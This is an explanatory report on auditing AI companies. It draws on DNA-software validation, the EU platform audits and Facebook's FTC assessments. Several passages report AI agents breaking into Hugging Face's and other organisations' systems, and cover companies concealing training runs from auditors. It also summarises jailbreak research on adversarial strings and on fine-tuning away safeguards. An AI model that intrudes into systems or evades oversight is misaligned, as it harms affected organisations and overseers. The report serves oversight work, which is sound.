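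The biggest gap was in testing the analysts' work. The standard's drafters wanted assurance about the result that reaches the court, which depends on the analyst as well as the software. But the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the program the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. New York's 2021 tests used analysts' own estimates, and analysts guessed too low for 25 of the 40 five-person samples. The program's results then wrongly indicated that some real contributors were non-contributors. Where the New York laboratory saw other errors, it wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct them, but it did not test whether analysts would.

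None of the laboratories set a clear pass mark in advance. In Maryland's tests the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of real contributors, but the laboratory reported that the software had performed "as expected". All five laboratories tested accuracy only on samples from one person, which are among the easiest, although the standard also allows simple two-person mixtures. Maryland used one four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave similar answers, while New York used eight samples of varying complexity in 2021.

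The factsheet says that these tests should establish the range of DNA profiles on which the program works. No laboratory used the errors it found to set such a range. New York's 2016 report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution" where the program had missed real contributors.

Jin and colleagues blame the way the standard divides up the testing. One requirement covers accuracy and related measures, and a laboratory can meet it by testing the software with the correct number of contributors. Another covers the information that analysts enter, and a laboratory can meet it by changing that number and noting whether the ratio goes up or down. Neither requires the laboratory to find out how often a wrong number produces a wrong answer. The standard also doesn't say who must do the testing, and a memo at the start of the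 Colorado report suggests that the developer supplied the summary and data.

These findings have limits. Only one of the five reports claims to follow ASB 018, and three are older than the standard, so the laboratories were not exploiting its loopholes. Since 91 laboratories use STRmix, there should be around 100 such reports, and the five public ones may not be typical. An official assessor might read the standard more strictly. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this software, so they know it well but also have a point of view about it. The study shows that a laboratory could truthfully claim compliance without knowing when its results become unreliable, but it does not show that any particular result was wrong.

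The researchers want each laboratory to state its own error-rate limit, which its tests could show it has exceeded, rather than have the standard dictate a single rate for all. Before choosing what to test, each laboratory should also list the kinds of sample it plans to analyse. The researchers recommend that standards specify who must do each task and the minimum that counts as doing it. They also want people from outside the laboratories, especially defence lawyers, to help write the standards, because the laboratories will naturally ask for flexibility.

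### Paperwork that leaves the work alone

ASB 018 advised laboratories to review their older tests and add to them where necessary. None of the three laboratories with reports from before 2020 had posted an update to the repository. They may have done the work privately, but Jin and colleagues suspect that the standard matched what laboratories already did.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as auditing spread beyond company accounts, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems were meant to control. An organisation can then create procedures for auditors to inspect and carry on as before, which Power called decoupling. An audit may also distort the work itself, as staff concentrate on whatever leaves a good record, which he called colonisation. An AI company could have both problems at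 once if its ethics committee kept its minutes in order but had no effect on the engineers' work, and the engineers tuned a model until it did well on the audited test.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found something similar in American workplaces. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and created complaints procedures and diversity programmes. In her book *Working Law* (2016), she argued that many of these amounted to symbolic compliance: they looked like obedience to the law but did little to change how managers treated people. Hetzler's review of the book quotes her description of diversity programmes as "little more than cosmetic compliance". A firm could answer every complaint within two days, and so satisfy an auditor who samples the complaints file, while the same managers go on promoting the same sort of person.

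Such programmes are not always empty. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that managers' reworking of legal duties does not always hold equality back. Another essay on the book, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. The answer may depend on how much power they have over decisions. A complaints office that can reverse a promotion is harder to ignore than one that can only record an objection. An auditor can check which kind a firm has by asking for the last promotion the office reversed.

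### When courts accept the paperwork

Empty procedures do more damage when the people meant to enforce the law accept them as evidence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It looked for judicial deference, where a judge took the existence of a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on features of the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

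Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity. The law is vague about what compliance requires, so employers devise their own version, and courts gradually adopt it as the meaning of the law. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. Some of the employees who lost may have had weak cases anyway, and a judge who already doubts a claim may cite the employer's policy as one more reason to reject it. The correlation therefore does not show how many cases employers won because judges deferred to them.

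Courts have also begun to count compliance with standards in favour of letting juries hear results from DNA software. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court did so for a genotyping program that met the relevant standards, including the forensic board's, though compliance was one factor among several. But if a laboratory can comply with ASB 018 by testing two samples, compliance should not count for much.

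Other judges excluded results in *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025) because the samples fell outside the range for which the laboratory had shown that the software worked. The laboratory's own audit protected the defendant in these cases, as it is supposed to, but only because the tests had established a range. None of the five reports that Jin and colleagues examined established one, so a sceptical judge would have had much less basis for excluding a result.

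Regulators who are short of staff are also tempted to check only that an audit exists. An official can confirm in a few minutes that a company has an audit report, but may need weeks and a statistician to judge whether the audit was done well.

### Compliance and adequacy

The DNA laboratories could satisfy the standard, but nobody had to show that the standard was good enough. A compliance audit checks whether the auditee did what a rule or its own published policy requires. An adequacy assessment instead judges whether the measures are good enough to control the risk, regardless of the policy.

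Suppose a company's policy says that before releasing a new chatbot, staff must try 20 times to get it to explain how to make a dangerous poison. If all 20 attempts fail, the company may release it. A compliance auditor finds that staff tested the right version on time, made all 20 attempts and recorded the results honestly. Every attempt failed, so the company passes the audit without criticism.

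Suppose the model gives the instructions in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 in a row fail is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the model will usually pass. If members of the public then make 10,000 similar attempts, about 100 will succeed. Staff would need 299 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1%. That conclusion would also assume that their attempts resembled those of real attackers, who vary their methods and tell each other what works.

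An adequacy assessor would raise all this and would also have to say how rare is rare enough, which the company could reasonably dispute. A compliance auditor only has to check whether staff made the 20 attempts, so two auditors should agree. That is an advantage when a court or regulator has to act on the finding.

A company that faces only compliance audits has a reason to promise little. If it promises a few test attempts and completes them, it passes, while a rival that promises 5,000 and stops at 4,800 fails, even though the rival knows far more about its model. In an adequacy assessment, an assessor who reads an excellent policy but never checks the records may approve safeguards that the company never put in place. A law can require either check or both, so anyone relying on the result needs to know which one the auditor carried out.

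### What narrow audits and checklists do well

Narrow audits are still useful. They are cheap enough to repeat every year or with every new version, and if everyone uses the same method, outsiders can compare the results. A broad inquiry into a company may turn up more, but its conclusions depend heavily on who conducted it. The DNA study can even support the case for narrow audits. Jin and colleagues complain partly that the standard leaves too much open, and most of their recommendations would make it more specific and so more like a checklist.

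HireVue's critics also disagree about whether a weak audit is worse than none. Engler grants in his Brookings paper that ORCAA's audit produced slightly more transparency than a private review would have, and may have led to improvements. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) are harsher in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, writing that current approaches to AI auditing "can be actively harmful" and that internal audits easily become "safety-washing". Which view is right probably depends on how people use the audit. A weak audit does little harm if the company reads it and learns from it. But if an employer stops checking a hiring tool because of the audit, or a judge stops asking questions, people can be left worse off than if there had been no audit.

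The evidence that checklists make surgery safer is mixed, although defenders of simple checks often cite their good reputation there and in aviation. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals in eight cities and found that after the checklist was introduced, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant improvement in either rate when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists. Both studies compared results before and after without a control group, so neither is conclusive. The results may differ because the eight hospitals had a team helping them change how they worked, while many in Ontario were meeting a requirement.

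Checklists work best when people already know which steps prevent harm. For example, a sponge left inside a patient causes injury, and counting the sponges helps prevent that. Anyone in the room can see whether the count took place. The next operation will be similar enough for the same list to apply, and if something goes wrong, the hospital will often find out within days. In aviation, investigators study crashes and near misses, and manufacturers and airlines revise their checklists in response. The pilot who reads out the list also shares the passengers' risk if a step is missed.

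AI systems meet these conditions only partly. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the company tested the same version it released, kept the logs, and gave applicants the notice the law requires. These steps are visible, and skipping any of them makes later problems harder to find. It is much less certain which tests of a model predict harm once millions of people use it. After the audit, the developer may also change the model, or a customer may use it for something new.

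Feedback is also poor, because a rejected applicant rarely learns that software was responsible, and one rejection does not reveal a pattern. Engler points out that a financial auditor who misses a fraud may be disgraced when the client goes bankrupt, but a company does not fail because its algorithm discriminates. Unless someone counts the harm that follows a clean audit, nobody can find out which items on an AI checklist are worth keeping.

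## What a company-wide audit examines and what access it needs

An accurate audit of one AI system can still give a false picture of the company behind it. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake, judging the whole from a part, an abstraction error. A company-wide audit aims to avoid it by examining how an organisation builds, uses and oversees all its AI, including its decisions, controls and incidents.

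An audit that correctly finds a developer's public chatbot well controlled can still mislead a customer or regulator who relies on it to judge the whole company. The developer may also run an experimental model for its own engineers, and a version with looser filters for one large customer. It may later connect the chatbot to a search engine or relax a filter, which changes how the product behaves without changing the underlying model. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may carry them out when other software splits the task into small steps. A thief who copies the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without any filters.

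### What the auditor covers, and the evidence to ask for

A company-wide audit starts from an inventory of models and systems, including those in training, in internal use or built for a single customer. The auditor can't rely on the company's own register alone, so they compare it with records kept for other reasons, such as computing bills, customer contracts and the list of services now running. If a large cluster of chips ran for six weeks and no model on the register accounts for it, the company has to explain why. Brundage and colleagues point out that such a gap could mean the company doesn't understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor. A bank that buys its AI from others could face the same check, based on purchase orders and software licences.

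The auditor also needs to know who has the power to approve or stop a release. A written policy will name a person or committee, but better evidence is in the minutes of their meetings, the test results available to them, and the dates of sign-off and launch. The auditor can test whether this power is real by asking about the last release that anyone delayed or refused.

Staff often use models that the public never sees, sometimes with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public product. The auditor would ask who approved the internal use of these models, which files and tools they can reach, and what the logs show they did. An audit limited to released products would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems.

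On security, the auditor wants a list of everyone who can copy the model weights, the date of its last review, the access logs, and the results of any tests in which hired attackers tried to break in. A company can protect its public product well but leave its research systems exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that intellectual property related to AI research has been stolen from at least two leading developers, and think other cases have probably stayed secret.

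Auditors need to check whether a company's incident log is complete and whether anyone acts on it. They can test completeness by looking in the log for failures that customers or newspapers reported. They can then take entries from the log and trace what the company changed in response. The log should also include near misses, because in aviation and nuclear power these have often been early warnings.

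Staff may know about problems that were never logged. The auditor can ask how many concerns employees raised, what happened to each, and whether departing staff had to sign agreements that stop them talking about the company. If a company of 2,000 people has no concerns on record, staff may not be reporting them or the company may not be recording them. The auditor can learn more by interviewing staff without a manager present and by talking to former employees.

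Finally, the auditor checks whether the company fixed the problems that earlier audits found. A company spreadsheet that marks every problem "closed" is weak evidence of this. For a technical fault, the auditor can repeat the test that exposed it rather than rely on the company's word. ORCAA relied on the company's word in its audit of HireVue.

Support for this wider scope has grown. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They want every leading developer to let evaluators examine its systems, its training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices, and any serious incidents.

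### An internal audit, stage by stage

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before releasing a product. The audit has five stages, each requiring the auditors or the product team to produce particular documents. They illustrated it with two invented projects, including a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

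1. In scoping, the auditors decide what the audit is for and which of the company's ethical principles apply. They review the intended use and assess who could suffer harm. For the photo booth, they might ask whether it will work equally well for people of every skin colour, and what happens to the pictures.
2. In mapping, they work out who is building the system and who made which decisions, partly through interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which people list the ways each part could fail, how likely each failure is and how serious it would be.
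3. In artifact collection, they gather the documents that the product team should have written. These include a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from, and a model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs on different groups. A missing document is itself a finding.
4. In testing, the auditors try the system out, including with inputs chosen to make it fail. They then rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
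5. In reflection, they compare the results with the expectations set during scoping, and agree with the product team on a plan to reduce the risks. They write a summary report and file the records so that a later reader can reconstruct the decisions. The company may decide not to release the product.

Internal auditors have an advantage over outsiders because they can talk to any engineer and find a fault while it is still easy to fix. But they work for the company, use principles it wrote as their criteria, and normally have no duty to report their findings to anyone outside it. The internal audit process also covers only one product at a time. It becomes company-wide only if the company applies it to every project, and even then it would not show whether a thief could copy the model weights. An outside auditor could use the documents it produces as evidence, and could start by checking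 which projects never went through it.

### Certifying a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers the policies, roles and routines that an organisation uses to direct its work on AI, which it calls an AI management system. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it. The organisation must assess and treat its risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, run internal audits and correct the failures they find. An annex lists 38 controls, such as a way for staff to report concerns, checks on data quality and a plan for telling users about incidents. The organisation can leave out a control if it gives a reason in a document called the statement of applicability.

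Certification to a management-system standard usually takes two visits by an outside certification body, which may be accredited. On the first visit, the auditor reads the documents and decides whether the organisation is ready for the second. On the second visit, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether people follow the procedures. For example, the auditor might choose one system, ask for its risk assessment, and find out whether the people named in it carried out the measures they promised. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

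This work can expose rules that staff don't follow and risks that nobody is responsible for managing. But the certificate is for the management system, so readers need the test results to know how the models behave. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum score for any model, and the organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. One lender might accept a gap of ten percentage points between the approval rates of equally creditworthy men and women, while another accepts two. If both have documented and reviewed their limits and kept within them, an auditor could certify both lenders without testing either model on a loan application.

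The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a certificate may apply to only one product line or office. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may similarly take a narrow evaluation of safety controls as an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but HireVue's publicity is a good example of the problem. Desai also reports that the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a service that pairs an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

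### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their proposal for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. An audit of a developer's software, hardware and governance could last three weeks or several years, so they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusions.

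| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in documents. Takes most of the company's statements on trust. |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; incident and decision records; interviews across several departments | Can find negligence, cherry-picked test results and departures from policy in the areas sampled. Assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. |
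| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Can find most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Could miss deception that corrupts the monitoring itself. |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. Could miss entirely new methods of evasion. |

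The levels measure confidence in the finding, so a high level does not mean that a company is safe. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

An example shows the difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Suppose a company made 40 release decisions last year and skipped the required approval for four of them. An auditor who picks ten decisions at random has about a 30% chance of missing all four. A larger sample would reduce that risk, but it would not help if the company had removed the four decisions from the list before handing it over. To detect the removal, the auditor needs records that the company could not easily edit, such as a reliable account of what its chips were doing. This is why AAL-3 includes detailed accounting of computing power.

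Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For example, they say this second group might be the companies that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They don't say who should undergo the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, which were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They imagine that AAL-4 could be used, for instance, to check that the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

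The minimum they propose, AAL-1, falls short of the company-wide auditing they argue for, which starts in full at AAL-2. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They accept that an audit at this level reveals relatively little about the company beyond the one system examined, and that its conclusions go out of date quickly. A developer that met only the minimum would therefore still leave outsiders exposed to most of the abstraction errors that the proposal is meant to prevent.

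### Querying, inspecting and asking

With black-box access, an auditor can send a system inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary user does. White-box access also lets the auditor read the model's weights, watch the values it computes as it processes an input, and calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. The auditor may also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Auditors can also look outside the model by reading documents, code and training data and interviewing staff.

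Most audits of leading models have relied on queries. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is not enough, partly because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when given one particular sequence of four words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10¹⁶ such sequences, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have a one in ten billion chance of finding it. White-box access lets the auditor use the model's own calculations to decide where to search, though it does not guarantee success. The auditor can also still run every test available with black-box access.

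Experiments on attacks suggest that auditors can find more weaknesses if they can do more than query a model. Zou and colleagues (2023) used the internals of openly available models to find strings of apparent gibberish that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see, so an auditor limited to queries can sometimes use attacks developed on open models. Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. An auditor who only sent harmful questions to the original model might have seen it refuse every one, and would not have learned how easily a customer could remove its safeguards.

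Auditors who can only query a product may also be unable to tell which part of it is responsible for a response. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if the filter later fails or someone steals the model without it. This is why auditors would be able to switch the filters off even at AAL-1.

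Documents help auditors decide what to test and how to read the results. Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors the developer's methods, data and internal test results as well as the model. If the training data contain the answers to a test, for example, a high score may reflect memory more than ability, and an auditor who sees only the model's answers may not be able to tell.

Interviews can then show how far practice departs from the documents. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a toolkit for running them. The assessor first draws up a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, then asks each person questions designed to reveal whether they did it. A separate scoring guide covers both the process and the quality of its results.

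The case for black-box testing is still good. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. It works on any kind of model and carries less risk of exposing secrets. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the same system the public uses, with the same settings, and the company passes the queries on honestly. Auditors at AAL-2 would check the first condition by comparing statistical signatures of the audited and released models.

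The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the question. For a bias audit of a hiring tool, good records of real applicants may be more useful than the model's weights, as the simulations by Goyal and colleagues suggest. Queries give much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a single rare success can matter and the model or its developer may be hiding something. The evidence for Casper and colleagues' position comes mainly from laboratory research on attacks and model internals. It shows that auditors could find more with more access, but not how often real audits have missed something important for lack of it.

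Outsiders can have good access without being auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers sometimes bring in third parties to design specialised tests or to add staff during busy periods. This work has less to do with checking the developer's safety claims. Readers need to know what job the outsiders had and what they could see. For this reason, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter includes a similar condition.

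### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. A model's weights can be worth a lot of money, internal test results may describe how to misuse the model, and customers' conversations are private. An auditor with several clients could also pass one developer's ideas to another, even by accident.

Casper and colleagues group the possible protections into technical, physical and legal ones. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and give the auditor an interface for running analyses on them, so the auditor never holds a copy. For more sensitive work, the auditor can use a monitored computer at the company's offices. Contracts can make the auditor liable for a breach.

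Companies negotiating a merger already use similar arrangements. Each side may need to assess prices or plans that would be unlawful or unwise to share with a competitor. A "clean team" therefore reads them in a closed environment and is kept away from the business decisions they could influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing this practice, and also dividing an audit so that no one person sees everything. Newer methods are less proven. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tested software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that lets each side keep its material hidden from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

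The auditor needs to keep its tests secret too, because a developer that can watch them can train its next model to pass them. A secure environment should therefore also stop the company from seeing or influencing what the auditor does.

Some companies will cite confidentiality to avoid awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, with a fair process for settling disputes. Financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client withholds evidence. Under this rule, a developer could still keep its secrets, but it would not get a clean report.

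### Cost, and the danger of a longer checklist

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though they call the uncertainty very high. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. These sums could be prohibitive for a start-up but are small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, though its senior engineers' time may be harder to spare. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group based in Washington, has also warned of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). These are rules that can protect large companies because they are too expensive for rivals to follow.

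The depth of an audit should match the risk. A hospital that uses three purchased AI tools needs to know which tools it has, who can switch them off and whether anyone reads the complaints. An auditor could cover that in days, without unannounced inspections of the hospital's computer chips. For developers, Brundage and colleagues would also vary how often auditors check each part. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for a product's day-to-day behaviour. Automation may lower the price over time, but Brundage and colleagues expect some of the saving to go on more thorough tests as the risks grow.

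A wider scope does not by itself prevent the box-ticking that Michael Power described. An auditor can confirm that a company has an inventory, a release committee, an incident log and a channel for staff concerns without learning whether any of them works. Such an audit would be shallow, and perhaps more misleading than a narrow one because it sounds thorough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

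Their remedy is to give auditors more freedom to choose the measures, repeat some of the company's own tests, and change the scope when something unexpected turns up. In practice, auditors would follow cases instead of counting documents. An auditor could take one release and ask what the testers found, who heard about it, what they decided, and whether the released product matched the one tested. But two good auditors may follow different cases and reach different conclusions, which makes companies harder to compare and findings harder to enforce. A sensible compromise would be a fixed list of things every auditor must check, with time set aside for whatever looks wrong.

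### A whole company, but only some of its harms

An auditor can examine all of a company's models, committees and servers and still consider only catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, overlook the most important ways risks arise, or protect AI companies more than the public. They cite New York City's hiring law as an example of a scope too narrow to change what employers do. Their companion paper, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, adds that people disagree about what the key risks are. According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT has also observed that the AI industry's own proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and so may miss harms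 to civil rights and liberties.

The broader proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. They found that two state laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, leave out this last category entirely. An auditor who checked only what those laws require could miss some of the harms that families have complained about most.

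None of the examples they give under the four headings involves discrimination in hiring or lending. They also limit the proposal to companies that develop frontier models, and do not discuss auditing those that only use them. To check their categories, they reviewed 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents the categories did not cover were those that did not involve frontier systems and those that did no very significant harm. A specialised tool for ranking résumés is not a frontier system, so it would fall under the first exception. Discrimination by such a tool is also less likely to be recorded in a database, because rejected applicants rarely know about the software.

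One developer's model may create both catastrophic risks and risks to individuals, such as loan applicants, and much of the evidence an auditor needs is the same for both. An inventory of the developer's models lists the version sold to lenders as well as the one that might help someone build a weapon, and an incident log can record both a complaint about a refused loan and an attempted theft of model weights. There is still good reason to give catastrophic risks special attention, because they could affect millions of people at once and waiting for complaints would be a poor way to discover them. An auditor with expertise in biological weapons may also know little about employment law.

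*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) describes a range of scopes, from an open exploration of harms to the measurement of a single number. A company-wide audit could include some open exploration, in which the auditor reads a random sample of complaints and talks to people the company's customers use its systems on. At a developer that supplies lenders, the auditor might then hear from the women whose applications the loan officers turned down.

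## What audits of whole companies have found

Few audits come close to the company-wide design that Brundage and colleagues propose, but four records describe what auditors found when they looked beyond a single system. Two cover the compliance programmes of large online platforms. The research group METR produced the other two in 2026, a review of part of Anthropic's account of its own risks and an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

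### The European Union's yearly platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks how the service handles reports of illegal content, explains its recommendations, keeps a public archive of advertisements and gives data to researchers. The audit also covers the company's yearly assessment of "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections, and the steps it took to reduce them. Each audit covers one service, so Meta has separate audits for Facebook and Instagram.

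The independence rules are more detailed than New York City's. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. No firm may audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions.

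The European Commission set out the audit method in October 2023 in a delegated regulation, a set of detailed rules under the Act. The auditor's tests can include experiments on the platform's algorithms. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty with "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments (the company complied, but the auditor recommends improvements) or negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion on a point, the auditor must explain why in the report.

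The auditor also gives the service an overall grade, which is negative if any single conclusion is negative. If one platform failed one of its 60 duties by publishing a report late, and another failed 30 of 60, both would get a negative grade. Readers can therefore learn very little about which platform is safer by comparing overall grades.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited Meta's and Google's services, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. Holistic AI, an AI governance company, audited Wikipedia. FTI Consulting audited X and gave it a negative opinion. A negative opinion can mean one failed duty or many, so readers have to check the conclusion for each duty to see which ones X failed.

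Even those are hard to compare, because many of the duties are vague. For example, the Act requires platforms to assess their risks "diligently" without specifying how much work that takes. Under the delegated regulation, the company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can reject a weak benchmark, but two platforms may still pass an audit of the same duty under different benchmarks. The DNA laboratories had similar freedom under their standard.

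Research on the audits has been mostly critical. Before the Act passed, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that platforms could capture auditors who depend on them for business. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues (2026) read a selection of the published reports on three duties that involve algorithms: not profiling children for advertising, explaining how recommendations work, and not using sensitive data to target advertisements. They found that the audits used inconsistent methods and lacked technical depth. They suggest that auditors should simulate users and record what the platform shows them, much as civil-rights testers once posed as tenants and recorded how landlords treated them.

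A platform with a grade below positive has one month to write a plan that adopts the auditor's recommendations or justifies refusing them. It must also publish the audit report and the plan, though it may remove confidential material, so outsiders can see each year what the company agreed to fix.

It is harder to credit the audits with any penalty. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But it had opened that case in December 2023, about eight months before the first audits were due, so the audits did not start the case, though they may have supplied evidence later.

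### The assessments of Facebook's privacy programme

Facebook's case is the best evidence that a broad scope is not enough, although it is older and does not concern AI. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of deceiving users about who could see their information. The settlement order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to have a privacy programme covering all its products. An independent professional had to assess the programme after 180 days and then every two years, for 20 years.

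Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to assess whether the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. In its reports for February 2013 to February 2015 and for the following two years, PwC concluded that they were.

During the first of those periods, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data through a personality quiz app on Facebook. Roughly 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect information about users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. He broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

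Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015, during PwC's next assessment period. It asked Kogan and the consultancy to delete the data and accepted their word that they had. It did not tell the people affected until 2018, when the story became a scandal.

PwC's scope covered all of this, since developers' access to users' data was part of the privacy programme. But PwC examined an assertion by Facebook's management that the controls worked. That kind of examination starts from the company's own list of controls and checks that each one ran as described.

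A control might require every developer to accept Facebook's data policy. If 1,000 developers sign up and all of them tick the box, the control has worked perfectly, but an assessor would need a separate test to learn whether any of them then sold the data. The FTC alleged in 2019 that Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access, and that its enforcement against them often depended on whether it made money from the relationship. If so, Facebook had a real policy but enforced it partly for show, which is close to what Michael Power meant by decoupling.

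In PwC's defence, reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, and Facebook deliberately gave apps access to friends' data at the time, so in a sense no control had failed when Kogan's app collected it. But that means PwC was checking compliance with a design that nobody had asked it to evaluate. The lawyer Megan Gray made a related criticism of such orders in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018): the FTC asked for "assessments", which allow much more reliance on what management says than the public would expect of an audit.

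The FTC received PwC's reports, and the public could read only heavily redacted copies. Neither version led to action before the press exposed the affair. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which kept the assessments' broad scope but changed the evidence they require. The FTC must now approve the assessor, who has to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions.

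### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The 186-page August 2026 edition includes systems that the public cannot use, including an unreleased model called Model 2 that staff "heavily used", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It raised this rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

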